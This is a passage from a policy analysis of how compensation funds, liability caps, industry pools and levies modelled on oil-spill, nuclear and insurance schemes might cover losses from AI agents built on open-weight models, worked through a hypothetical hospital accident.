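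The company paid all its available assets, just over $43m, in penalties, removal costs and compensation for damage to natural resources. It also handed over a $432m trust fund, about ten times as much, which had been set aside in advance to plug the wells and clean up the site.

The victims of BP's spill were fortunate that BP was rich and willing to pay. If a company like Taylor had caused a spill of the same size, the victims would have borne most of the loss, whatever the limit on its liability. A large AI developer that released weights might behave as BP did, since it would have a business to protect, but a modifier like B would have neither the money to pay nor much of a reputation to lose.

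### A tax that keeps lapsing

Oil companies have financed most of the fund through a tax on each barrel. Refinery operators pay it on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on petroleum products. Congress has let the tax expire three times.

| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995 to early 2006 | None |
| April 2006–2008 | 5 cents |
| 2009–2016 | 8 cents |
| 2017–2018 | 9 cents |
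| 2019 | None |
| 2020–2025 | 9 cents |
| From 1 January 2026 | None, unless Congress renews the tax |

The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that the tax that finances the oil spill fund had lapsed again, leaving refineries to pay only the separate Superfund tax of 18 cents a barrel.

Despite these gaps, the fund's balance grew from $485m in fiscal 2006 to $9.6bn at the end of fiscal 2024. The fund also receives fines, including $76m a year until 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon settlement. It earned $362m in interest in fiscal 2024, and interest has recently exceeded what Congress spends from the fund. Some people therefore see no need to renew the tax. Opponents of the lapse argue that it gives the industry a tax break and leaves the country more exposed to a disaster. One of them, a commentator on the progressive site Common Dreams,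 puts the lost revenue at about $500m a year.

The fund's balance is healthy largely because BP paid for the worst spill, Deepwater Horizon, itself. The present balance would cover six incidents at the $1.5bn cap, but only a seventh of what Deepwater Horizon cost. A new AI fund would start without this reserve. If its levy raised as much as the oil tax, it would take about three years to collect enough for one payment of $1.5bn, and the fund could be nearly empty if an accident happened in the first year.

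The tax also does not apply to some oil that the fund covers. The fund can pay for spills of "oil of any kind or in any form", but the tax applies only to crude oil as the tax code defines it. In 2011 the IRS concluded that this definition excludes crude from oil sands, so producers of that oil get the fund's protection without paying the tax. The cost to the fund is small as long as the government can recover its spending from whoever spilled the oil, but other producers have good reason to think the exemption unfair. Members of Congress have introduced bills to end it.

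### The hospital accident with a $40m limit

Suppose a law like the Oil Pollution Act covered AI agents, treated C as the responsible party for the agent it operates, and capped C's liability at $40m. To keep the figures comparable, assume that the law covers the whole $100m loss. C would be strictly liable, so the hospital would not have to prove that C had been careless or find out whose weights the agent ran on. C would pay $40m and the fund would pay the remaining $60m.

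| Situation | C pays | Fund pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps its limit | $40m | $60m | $0 |
| C loses its limit and has enough money | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| C loses its limit but has only $40m | $40m | $60m | $0 |
| C has closed and left no insurance | $0 | $100m | $0 |

The victims are paid in full in every case, which none of the rules in earlier sections could guarantee. The government can recover the fund's $60m from C only if the limit on C's liability does not apply because C was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety rule or failed to cooperate.

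C could also lose its liability limit because of B's conduct, since a responsible party answers for the gross negligence of those it has a contract with. This rule would probably apply if C had hired B to fine-tune the model. It is much less clear whether it would apply if C had only downloaded B's model under a public licence, since B would not have been working for C. The rule would therefore give C a reason to check its contractors, but perhaps also a reason to download models instead of hiring contractors.

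A's share is the weak point. C pays $40m, the same as under the joint rule when the court divides B's share between C and A. A would have paid $60m under that rule, but here it pays nothing as a responsible party, and the fund pays instead. The fund therefore covers the $50m orphan share of a firm that has vanished and also relieves a solvent firm that a court found 30% at fault.

Other laws may reduce this subsidy. The U.S. Code allows contribution claims against anyone liable "under this Act or another law", so C could sue A for negligence to try to recover part of its $40m. The fund also takes over any rights that the victims it has paid had under other laws. If the fund used those rights to collect A's full $30m, its cost would fall to $30m. But it would have to prove that A's carelessness contributed to the accident, and the usual bar on negligence claims for financial loss might defeat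 the claim. Better tracing could save the fund money here without making the hospital wait for the result.

The limit also affects how careful C is. Suppose there is a 2% chance of the $100m accident, and C could halve it by spending $600,000 on tests. The tests are worth doing because they would prevent $1m of expected harm. With a secure limit of $40m, however, they would save C only $400,000, so C would skip them. If skipping them broke a federal rule, C would lose its limit. Assuming it could pay, its expected cost would then be $2m without the tests and $1m with them, including the $600,000, so C would run the tests. A limit that depends on following good safety rules can therefore encourage more care than one that applies automatically.

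This part of the Act depends on separate, detailed federal standards for ships' construction, equipment and crews, which let an investigator check whether a ship broke a rule. AI agents have no comparable federal rules. If Congress copied the Act without first writing such rules, victims and the fund would usually have to prove gross negligence to remove the liability limit, so C's limit would be much more secure than a shipowner's.

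### The company that carries the oil

When a tanker spills oil, the responsible party under the Act is generally the ship's owner or operator, not the company that pumped the oil and sold it months earlier. A producer does pay when the spill is at its own site. BP was liable for Deepwater Horizon because the oil escaped from a well it had leased. In each case, liability falls on the party in charge of the place where the oil escaped.

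Applied to AI, this approach would make the company running the model responsible. A closed developer whose own agent caused the harm would be in BP's position. A developer that had published its weights would be more like an oil producer that had already sold its oil, because someone else was running the model when it caused harm. Under the Act's method, which lawyers call channelling, agencies and courts don't have to work out who caused a spill before anyone gets paid. That would help with open weights, where fault is hard to divide.

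The ARCH Act makes the opposite choice by charging the frontier developer and exempting deployers. Charging C is more practical in the hospital case, since the hospital knows C and C decided to connect the agent to the hospital's records. But if A faced no liability, its main incentive to do safety work would have to come from contribution claims, a regulator or concern for its reputation.

Congress made one exception for oil. Since the end of 2010, the owner of oil carried in a single-hulled tanker has also been a responsible party. The cargo owner can choose the ship, and a single hull offers less protection against a leak. A similar exception could make a base developer liable if it supplied its model to a deployer that lacked basic safeguards. This would suit developers that sign contracts with their customers better than those that publish weights, because a developer that publishes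 weights does not choose who modifies or deploys its model. Legislators could instead make developers liable if they publish weights without testing how easily others could remove the safeguards. That would be a new rule about how to release a model, and the comparison with ships would help little in deciding what it should require.

Under the Act, whoever was responsible for a ship or well immediately before its owner abandoned it remains responsible. A similar clause would stop a developer from escaping liability by announcing that it no longer supported a model, but it would not help if the developer had dissolved and its money was gone.

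### Losses that an AI fund would have to define

The most useful feature to copy would be the fund's ability to pay quickly without knowing who was responsible. This would help people harmed by anonymous modifiers or by attackers who leave no logs. Neither the joint rule nor Superfund's discount can help these victims. The Act defines a discharge as intentional or unintentional, so an AI law with the same wording could cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

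An AI fund would still need to establish that AI had caused the loss. People can see that a slick is oil even when no one knows which ship spilled it, but corrupted records might come from an AI agent, an ordinary hacker, a faulty update or a clerk's mistake. If the fund required proof that a model was involved, it would turn away many of the victims who most needed it. If it did not, it could end up insuring hospitals and banks against ordinary computer failures. A workable rule might accept circumstantial evidence, such as the speed and pattern of the commands, but it would probably lead to many disputes.

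The definition of an incident would matter even more. Under the Act, one incident can be a series of occurrences "having the same origin". This rarely causes trouble with oil, because a spill is usually a single event. But if C supplied the same agent to twenty hospitals, the same fault might cause a $100m loss at each, and the losses, $2bn in all, could count as one incident or twenty.

| How the law counts the accidents | C pays | Fund pays | Victims bear |
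|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty incidents | $800m | $1,200m | $0 |
| One incident | $40m | $1,500m | $460m |

If they count as one incident, C pays a single limit and the fund reaches its cap. If they count as twenty, C probably cannot afford $800m, and the fund has to cover whatever C cannot pay. An AI law would have to settle in advance how to count incidents, because every copy of a model has the same origin. In a catastrophe the size of Ramakrishnan's $200bn example, a fund capped at $1.5bn would cover less than 1% of the loss.

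A ship's tonnage is a reasonable basis for a liability limit because it gives some indication of how much oil the ship could spill. AI has no obvious equivalent. A small model with access to hospital records could do more damage than a very large one that only answers questions about cooking. A limit based on the deployer's revenue, or on what the agent can control, might reflect the danger better than one based on model size, but it would be harder to calculate and easier to dispute.

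The Act covers more kinds of damage than Superfund does. These include harm to property, lost profits and earnings, lost tax revenue, and the cost of extra public services provided by state and local governments. A similar fund for AI harms could therefore pay for the income the hospital lost while its systems were down. But lost income counts only if it results from damage to property or natural resources, and a court might not treat electronic records as property. The fund also refuses a claim to the extent that the claimant's own gross negligence caused the loss. A hospital that kept no backups through ordinary carelessness would probably still be paid, though it might have to bear part of the loss under ordinary fault rules.

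The fund's biggest gap is that it does not cover personal injury. Under an AI fund with the same coverage, a patient who received the wrong drug would have to sue. So would the people whose data the attackers stole from South Korean financial firms, unless they could show lost earnings caused by damage to property. The Act lets states impose further liability, but victims struggle to prove their claims against the makers of open models under those same state laws. An AI fund that copied the list of covered losses without adding injury and privacy would mostly protect institutions.

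An AI fund would also be harder to finance. Oil passes through a limited number of refineries and ports, where officials can count the barrels. Published weights pass through no such checkpoint, and nobody knows how many copies exist. An industry levy would be easiest to collect from companies that sell access to closed models. Open-weight models might then be in the same position as crude from oil sands, with the fund paying for the harm they cause while their developers contribute nothing.

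## Spreading a failed firm's share across the AI industry

An industry can build a reserve in advance through a levy, as oil companies do for spills, or wait until a firm fails and divide the unpaid bill among the firms still in business. In the hospital case, either method would move B's $50m share onto companies that mostly had nothing to do with the accident. A levy requires someone to decide what to tax, while billing the survivors works only if enough of them can pay.

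### Billing the surviving firms

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. Each state requires the insurers it licenses to join a guaranty association, which pays the policyholders of an insolvent member up to a limit. The association usually raises the money by charging the other members in proportion to the premiums they collect in that state.

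Friedman suggests charging firms according to their risk, estimated with a formula that includes training compute, the number of parameters and revenue from AI products. He bases this on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and charges riskier banks more. A developer that made itself safer would owe less when a rival failed only if the formula also counted safety practices directly. The three inputs he names mostly measure size, and a developer that doubled its safety testing would change none of them.

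Suppose such a pool covered the hospital accident and charged each firm the share shown below (the assessment base). D is a large developer with no connection to the accident.

| Firm | Share of the base | Own fault | Charge for B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $30m | $10m | $40m |
| C | 2% | $20m | $1m | $21m |
| D | 10% | $0 | $5m | $5m |
| All others | 68% | $0 | $34m | $34m |
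| Total | 100% | $50m | $50m | $100m |

The victims recover everything, and A and C pay much less than the $60m and $40m they would owe under the joint rule. But the surviving firms' bills grow quickly when more firms fail. If A had closed too, the pool would owe $80m and have only 80% of its original base. D's share would rise to 12.5%, and its bill would double to $10m.

Friedman's own scheme would not cover this accident. It is for catastrophes, and $100m is not one. In a shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, he also places the duty on frontier firms, which B isn't. A pool meant to help with open weights would have to cover the debts of small modifiers, whether or not it charged them.

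Legislators would also have to decide whether the pool pays before or after the other defendants. Under the joint rule, A and C must cover B's share, so a pool that paid last, and only what victims could not collect elsewhere, would pay nothing. Under several liability, it would pay the full $50m. The pool would therefore help victims most in the states that have abolished the joint rule, unless its statute required it to pay before A and C everywhere.

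The pool would also pay only if a court had found someone liable. Friedman says his scheme needs effective liability law, because firms will not fear a shared debt if courts rarely impose the original one. This leaves a large gap for open models. A victim cannot win a judgment against an anonymous modifier, so the pool would have no unpaid judgment to cover.

### Moral hazard and the exhaustion threshold

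The obvious objection is moral hazard, since firms may take more risk when others will bear part of the loss. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the pool pays nothing until the firm at fault has spent all it has. State guaranty associations similarly act only once an insurer is insolvent.

The threshold works as he claims for the firm itself. B still loses all its assets when there is a pool behind it, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. Any improvement has to come from the other members.

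Friedman considers letting the pool start paying before a failing developer has exhausted its assets. The developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety research, and a less scrupulous firm or a foreign competitor might buy its assets and hire its staff. The pool could start paying at a fixed sum, at a percentage of what the firm can pay, or when a designated authority decides. Any of these would bring back moral hazard, because a firm could keep some of its assets while its rivals paid. To limit this, he would make the rescued firm repay the pool over time and restrict its access to government grants.

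He also replies that moral hazard exists already. When a firm cannot pay for a disaster, its victims bear the unpaid cost, whereas a pool passes that cost to the rest of the industry, which is in a much better position to object. If members believe that the pool has made a rival reckless, they have more reason to put pressure on that rival.

*Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) found that property insurers owned by shareholders held riskier investments after their states set up guaranty funds, while those owned by policyholders did not. The likely reason is that customers stop worrying about an insurer's finances once someone else guarantees its promises. An AI pool could have a similar effect, because a hospital that knew the pool would cover its losses would have less reason to ask whether C's suppliers were insured. The insurers in the study mostly paid into the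 funds according to their size, though, so the result is weaker evidence against a pool that charged by risk.

### Paying a rival to be careful

Friedman argues that pooling liability would make rivals watch one another. He describes AI development as a race in which a firm that spends more on safety risks falling behind, even if every firm would prefer to slow down together. Under shared liability, each firm gains when the others become safer. He expects firms to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools that make models behave as intended, and perhaps form mutual insurers, as large American law firms have done. He would add an antitrust exemption to make clear that rivals may cooperate in these ways.

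Ramakrishnan's example of a $5bn developer and a $200bn accident shows how strong the incentive to fund a rival's safety could be. Moving from the basic safety regime to the comprehensive one cuts the risk of the accident from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the developer $145m worse off. If the accident happened, the pool would owe $195bn, and a firm with 10% of the base would owe $19.5bn. The move cuts that firm's expected bill from $195m to $19.5m, so it could pay the developer $145m and still be about $30m better off.

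This depends on the 10% firm being able to pay $19.5bn. If it were worth $2bn, the safer regime would save it only $18m, and the judgment-proof problem would have moved from the developer to the pool. Each member would also rather another member paid for the improvement.

A pool can give a dozen large laboratories a reason to monitor one another, but it gives them little reason to monitor small modifiers. Suppose each of 10,000 fine-tuners has a one in 10,000 chance each year of leaving a $50m debt like B's. Together they would cost the pool about $50m a year on average, but each would cost it only $5,000, of which D would bear $500. D would not audit a fine-tuner to avoid a $500 cost. With open weights, much of the risk may come from these small modifiers.

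### What the nuclear industry would owe

The closest working example among dangerous technologies is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed compensation for American nuclear accidents since 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site must carry the most liability insurance the market sells, currently $500m. If an accident costs the public more than that, the companies that run the country's large reactors owe an equal share of the excess for each reactor, up to about $158m per reactor. The industry calls these charges retrospective premiums because companies pay them only after an accident.

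With 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer could raise $15bn, and a 5% surcharge can be added if that isn't enough. The total for one accident is about $16.3bn. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress then decides whether victims get more and where the money would come from.

The $15bn is not set aside in advance. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7m in any one year, so the industry would pay at most about $2.3bn a year and would need more than six years to pay the full charge. The annual limit protects the surviving companies, but victims might have to wait. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the agency that licenses the reactors, a federal court must approve a plan of priorities before payments exceed 15% of the available money.

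No accident has ever reached the second layer. The largest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71m. Within days, insurers were advancing living expenses to evacuated families. Supporters cite such payments as proof that the system pays quickly, while critics call the liability limit a subsidy that hides the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90bn. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn.

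Several features that make Price-Anderson work have no counterpart in AI. The reactors are few and similar, and one regulator inspects them all, so each operator can expect the others to meet a known standard, which makes equal charges tolerable. Operators also can't easily leave the pool. One unit of the San Onofre plant in California stopped producing power in 1992 and is still a member. An AI developer could dissolve, move abroad or drop below a size threshold as soon as a disaster looked likely, so a statute would have to base membership on a date before the accident.

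Price-Anderson also places all the liability for an accident on the reactor's owner, whichever supplier made the faulty part, so it is clear whose debt the pool covers. A similar rule for AI would suit the hospital better than a dispute over A's, B's and C's percentages, but somebody would have to choose which of them would bear all the liability.

### What a levy could tax

If a levy is collected in advance, members that disappear after a disaster have already paid. The levy can also compensate victims when nobody has identified who harmed them. The difficulty is finding something to tax that officials can count and that corresponds to the risk.

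Training compute is the easiest candidate to measure for large models, because most large training runs take place in a few data centres that keep records. At $1m for every 10^25 operations, a developer would owe $10m for a training run of 10^26 operations. The charge would treat open and closed models alike. But the developer of a model that nobody uses would owe as much as the developer of one with a billion users if both took the same compute to train. B would owe almost nothing because its fine-tuning used little compute, although B caused half the harm, and a laboratory that trained abroad would owe nothing.

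A tax on developers' revenue would rise with use, but it would collect nothing from developers who give their weights away. A fee for each release would cover free models, but anonymous uploaders would not pay it, and it would charge a harmless student project as much as a dangerous model unless someone first graded models by risk. Download counts measure use poorly, which is also a problem for market-share liability, and taxing downloads would encourage people to get copies from other sites.

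A tax on deployers' revenue would most closely resemble the oil tax, which refineries pay on both domestic and imported crude. C would pay tax on its revenue from the hospital's agent, even if the model inside it was free, foreign or both.

| Tax base | Closed developer at home | A, if it earns nothing | Foreign developer of free weights | Private user of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
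| Training compute | Pays | Pays for large runs | Pays only if it trained here | Pays nothing |
| Developer's revenue | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays only on sales here | Pays nothing |
| Releases | Pays if paid access counts | Pays | Pays only through a domestic site | Pays nothing |
| Downloads | Pays nothing | Pays on an unreliable count | Pays only through a domestic site | Pays nothing |
| Deployer's revenue | Pays on its own products | C pays instead | Its deployers here pay instead | Pays nothing |

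The last column shows the weakness of each option. South Korea could not have taxed the training of the Chinese model used against its banks, there may have been no download to count, and an illicit reseller would have been very unlikely to file a tax return. A tax on AI chips or rented computing power would cover some private use, but also weather forecasting and film animation.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. A levy on deployers would at least collect some money from the local firm in the country where its patients live.

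### Should a developer with no revenue pay?

If open-weight developers pay nothing, customers of closed models will pay for harms caused by open ones. Closed developers would object, as oil companies object to the exemption for oil sands, and they would have better reason to, because the fund could seldom recover its money from someone who anonymously modified an open model. The argument for an exemption is that a university has no customers to whom it could pass on a charge. But the firms that build on its work benefit most from it, and they do have revenue.

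Charging deployers fits both points fairly well. The fund could add a surcharge when the base model's developer had not published results for a standard set of safety tests, including one of how easily fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. If the ordinary rate were 0.5% and C earned $10m a year from its agent, it would pay $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 if it had built on a model without those results. A could then stay exempt but still face some pressure from its users to test. A large company that gives away weights to sell its cloud services would not need an exemption, since a tax on deployers' revenue could include its cloud sales.

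### Who could claim, and what they would have to prove

A guaranty association pays claims that an insolvent insurer already owed. An AI fund could likewise pay only people with an unpaid court judgment, which would keep out weak claims but also exclude anyone harmed by a model that an unidentified person had modified. British motor insurers avoid this problem by jointly funding a bureau that compensates victims of untraced as well as uninsured drivers. A similar AI fund would also have to establish that AI was involved in the harm, which is harder than establishing that a car was involved in a road accident.

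The American vaccine injury programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. It uses presumptions when the cause of an injury is doubtful. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear, and a claimant who fits the table does not have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. An AI fund could have its own table, and might presume that an agent caused a loss if the destructive commands came from an account assigned to an agent and arrived faster than a person could type them.

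| Situation | Unpaid judgment required | Proof that some AI system caused the loss | Presumption from listed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is known but has no money | Paid | Paid | Paid if the signs are there |
| An anonymous modifier is at fault | Not paid | Paid | Paid if the signs are there |
| No logs or model file survive | Not paid | Rarely paid | Sometimes paid |
| An ordinary software fault is to blame | Not paid | Not paid | Sometimes paid by mistake |

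Under a generous standard, some people will therefore be paid who should not be. Wrongly paying a patient's $20,000 claim costs little, and investigating the claim could cost more than paying it. Wrongly paying a hospital's $85m claim would cost far more, so it would make sense to use presumptions for individuals and require fuller proof from institutions, which can afford experts and should be keeping logs. The schemes allowed by the EU's product liability directive would exclude organisations altogether.

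The limit on each payment would determine whom the fund helped. Many state guaranty associations pay no more than $300,000 on most claims against a failed property or liability insurer. Under that limit, the hospital would receive less than 1% of the $42.5m it could not recover under several liability. A fund meant for institutions would need a much higher limit, and probably a rule that injured people are paid first if the money runs short.

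Finally, the fund should be able to recover from those at fault. If it paid the hospital and the agencies the full $100m, it could take over their claims and pursue A for $30m and C for $20m. It would get nothing from B. Recovery would depend on the same evidence victims need now. But a fund that handles hundreds of claims could maintain a provenance laboratory and reuse its findings, while a single hospital would start from nothing. Even so, the oil fund recovers little of what it spends, and anonymous modifiers should be harder to trace than ships.

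### How large would the fund have to be?

Nobody has the data to set a levy properly, so these figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Suppose that each year 10,000 people have valid claims averaging $20,000, and that four accidents like the hospital's each leave $50m unpaid. Claims then total $400m. If the fund recovers $40m from those responsible and spends $40m on administration, it needs $400m a year. With $100bn of taxable AI revenue, the levy would be 0.4%. If both kinds of claim were three times as common, it would be 1.2%.

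If the large accidents were independent of one another, eight or more would happen in about one year in twenty, adding at least $200m to that year's cost. A modest reserve could cover that. But one faulty model can be running in many places and cause many accidents at once. If the agent had failed at twenty hospitals in one week, the unpaid shares would come to $1bn, or two and a half times the whole annual levy.

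A fund that paid victims first and sued afterwards, as the oil fund can, would also need more cash. It would pay $400m at the start for the four large accidents instead of $200m, and would recover the extra $200m only if it won its cases against firms like A and C.

If a developer that can pay $5bn causes the $200bn accident described earlier, the fund must cover the remaining $195bn. If such an accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost to the fund is only $195m a year, less than the fund would spend on small claims. But a reserve built up at that rate could not cover a $195bn payout. The options are shown below, with interest rates measured after inflation.

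| How the industry pays the $195bn | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A reserve from $400m a year, without interest | Almost 490 years of saving |
| A reserve from $5bn a year, at 2% interest | About 29 years of saving |
| Equal charges on 20 firms after the accident | $9.75bn from each firm |
| A government loan repaid over 30 years, at 3% interest | About $9.9bn a year |

A fund built up in advance would be too small if an accident happened next year. Charging the surviving firms afterwards would raise the money faster, but the accident might also have destroyed much of their business. If the government lent the money, victims could be paid at once, and the industry would repay the loan at about 10% of its assumed revenue. The FDIC is a precedent, since it can borrow up to $100bn from the Treasury and repay it from charges on banks. If the industry shrank after the accident, taxpayers would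 cover whatever it could not repay.

A levy of well under 1% could probably pay for ordinary orphan shares and for harms whose culprit is unidentified. Charges on surviving firms suit losses of a few billion dollars, which are too large for the reserve but small enough not to ruin the members. Only the government could plausibly pay for larger losses, whatever the statute calls the payment.

### Charging for models already released

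A levy that starts now would not cover models that are already public. Vermont and New York have tried to charge an industry retroactively through climate superfund laws, both passed in 2024. These laws require large fossil fuel companies to help pay for adapting to climate change, in proportion to the emissions from fuel they extracted or refined years ago. *State Climate Superfunds* (Rothschild, 2026) defends such laws as a way to relieve taxpayers, who would otherwise bear nearly all the cost of adaptation.

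New York's law sets the total at $75bn over 25 years. It covers emissions from 2000 to 2024 and applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons. A company with 5% of the assessed emissions would owe $3.75bn, or $150m a year, without any finding of fault. Vermont's law covers 1995 to 2024 and uses the same threshold. According to a survey by the law firm Pillsbury, Vermont's treasurer is due to report the total cost in January 2027, and the first bills would go out in about July 2028.

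New York cannot currently collect. On 31 August 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law preempts the state's act. Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) explains that she relied on a 2021 appeals court decision against New York City, which had sued oil companies over climate damage. She held that the Clean Air Act does not let a state impose liability for pollution from outside its borders. A second federal judge blocked the law in September. New York is appealing both rulings, as *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) reported in late October.

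In Vermont, a judge heard arguments in March 2026, and the challenges were still pending in September. Vermont and New York are in the same federal appeals circuit, so the 2021 decision binds federal trial courts in both states. The Supreme Court may change the law in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a case about whether federal law bars state claims for harm from worldwide emissions. It scheduled the hearing for 5 October 2026. Roughly ten other states have considered similar laws, according to *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act* (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

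The main ground of these rulings would not apply to AI, because Congress has passed no AI law like the Clean Air Act. Judge Sannes held separately that New York could not bill foreign producers at all, because doing so would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. That reasoning might apply to AI, since a state that billed Chinese laboratories for weights they had published in China would invite the same objection. A tax on what deployers earn inside the state would be much easier to defend, and Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the levy itself.

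A retrospective levy on AI would also need a record of past activity as good as the oil industry's, where companies know roughly how many barrels they produced in 2003. Training compute is probably the best available figure for models, and a charge based on it would fall on the few base developers that can still pay and miss those that have closed.

### Proposals for AI compensation funds since 2017

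In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a fund for damage that no insurer covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to the fund might be allowed limited liability in return. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund. A registration number could work for a machine in a factory, but anyone who copies a model's weights can omit the number.

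In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended compensation funds for victims who were entitled to damages but could not collect them. It also suggested treating people badly injured by cybercrime like victims of violent crime, who can claim compensation from the state in many countries. This was one of the few official proposals to deal directly with cases where the culprit cannot be found.

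The Parliament was more cautious in October 2020. Its resolution on civil liability for AI relied on insurance and rejected an EU-level fund that would use public money to fill gaps in cover, though it encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional events with many victims. Its draft law would also have required an AI system's operator to compensate the victim if a third party, like B, had modified the system and was untraceable or had no money. In the hospital case, C would probably have had to pay in B's place. The Commission left this rule out of the liability law that it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew.

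Later proposals have concentrated on catastrophes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against harms too large for private insurers and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks and be paid in a way that rewards honest answers. Much of the fee income would go to safety research. That makes sense if the aim is prevention, but the money would not be available to victims, so in practice their compensation would depend on the government's promise to pay.

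Tran compares vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental schemes as possible models for a global system, without proposing a particular institution. She doubts that governments competing over AI would agree to share its costs. She also questions the use of public money. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone, but it is less clear why taxpayers should cover harms caused by a private company's chatbot. An industry levy removes this objection for ordinary claims, but not for a $195bn loss, where the public would lend the money and bear the risk that the industry never repays it.

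Charging by risk reduces the unfairness of making careful firms pay for careless ones but cannot remove it, and careful firms can fairly object that no regulator yet checks their competitors. The usual reply is that somebody blameless has to bear B's $50m, and the AI industry at least profits from the technology, while the hospital's only connection with B was that C had used B's model. This is a good argument for asking AI companies to pay before patients do. It is weaker for a firm that sells a chess program than for one that sells agents to hospitals, so there is reason to set different rates for different uses.

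## How each rule would change the decision to release weights

Every way of covering B's $50m changes what A can expect to pay, and so may change whether A publishes its weights. A developer with a finished model can publish the weights, sell access through its own servers or keep the model to itself. If it cares only about money, it will choose the option that leaves it with the most money after the damages it expects to owe.

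### What A would choose

The accident odds in this comparison are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Publishing the weights would earn A $8m, mostly from people renting its cloud computers to run the model. Selling access would earn $5m, and keeping the model private would earn nothing. Any accident would be identical to the hospital's: it would cost $100m, A would be 30% at fault, and B would be unable to pay its half. If A publishes, the chance of one such accident is 10%, split into 6% in the first five years and 4% later. If A sells access, the chance is 2%, because A can watch for trouble and will switch the model off after five years.

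Under several liability, publishing therefore costs A 10% of $30m, or $3m, and leaves it $5m. The table shows the same calculation for the other rules. The five-year limit ends A's liability for published weights, as a clause of the ARCH Act would. The $20m limit caps what A pays for one accident and comes with a $1m levy on every model a developer offers, open or closed. Under the pool, A pays its own $30m and a fifth of B's $50m.

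| Rule | A pays per accident | Publishing leaves A | Selling access leaves A | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $8.0m | $5.0m | Publish |
| Several liability | $30m | $5.0m | $4.4m | Publish |
| Joint rule, five-year limit | $60m | $4.4m | $3.8m | Publish |
| Joint rule, no time limit | $60m | $2.0m | $3.8m | Sell access |
| $20m limit plus levy | $20m | $5.0m | $3.6m | Publish |
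| Several liability plus pool | $40m | $4.0m | $4.2m | Sell access |

The time limit matters more here than the joint rule does. It saves A $2.4m, enough for A to keep the weights public, because anyone hurt in the sixth year has no claim against A. The ARCH Act would be harsher if it covered the hospital, because A would owe the full $100m. A would then be left with $2m if it published the weights and $3m if it sold access.

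The levy does not affect whether A releases its weights or keeps its model closed, since A pays it either way. It can only discourage A from offering a model at all. Under a pool, A would also pay for accidents caused by other firms' models, but it would pay the same amount whatever it did with its own.

These results depend heavily on selling access being much safer than publishing, which it may not be. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20, compromised a closed model's safeguards. A developer that notices such tampering can cut the customer off, though Ramakrishnan points out that not every organisation has the capacity to monitor for it. If the chance of an accident from A's servers were above 5% instead of 2%, A would go back to publishing even under the joint rule with no time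 limit.

### Four developers under the same rules

A is a rich company, and the same rules affect other developers very differently. Suppose a start-up with $3m in assets would gain $2m by publishing a model or $1m by selling access. A university with a large endowment would gain $1.5m in grants and reputation by publishing, and would lose money if it tried to run a paid service. A foreign laboratory would gain $8m by publishing and has no assets in the victims' country that a court could seize. All three models are as risky as A's, and each developer would be 30% at fault.

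| Developer | Several liability | Joint rule, five-year limit | $20m limit plus levy | Several liability plus pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich firm | Publishes, keeps $5.0m | Publishes, keeps $4.4m | Publishes, keeps $5.0m | Sells access, keeps $4.2m |
| Start-up | Publishes, keeps $1.7m | Publishes, keeps $1.8m | Publishes, keeps $0.7m | Publishes, keeps $1.7m |
| University | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | Releases nothing | Releases nothing |
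| Foreign laboratory | Publishes, keeps $8.0m | Publishes, keeps $8.0m | Publishes, keeps $8.0m | Publishes, keeps $8.0m |

The start-up is judgment-proof, so rules that impose liability after an accident don't have much effect on it. It even does slightly better under the joint rule than under several liability, because the time limit shortens its exposure and a share of $60m affects it no more than a share of $30m. The levy does affect it, because it has to pay before release. A flat levy of $2m would stop this start-up from releasing anything, but it would stop careful and careless start-ups alike.

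Every rule deters the university, although its model is no more dangerous than the others, because it has enough money to be worth suing and gains too little from publishing to justify the risk. No rule deters the foreign laboratory. The table may overstate the university's problem, because it assumes fault whenever an accident happens. Under negligence, the university could spend $0.8m on tests that a jury would accept as reasonable care, owe no damages, and still gain $0.7m overall. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay another $1.5m in damages even if those tests halved the risk, so it would keep the model private. Legislators could also exempt universities, as the ARCH Act does.

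### Benefits that go to other people
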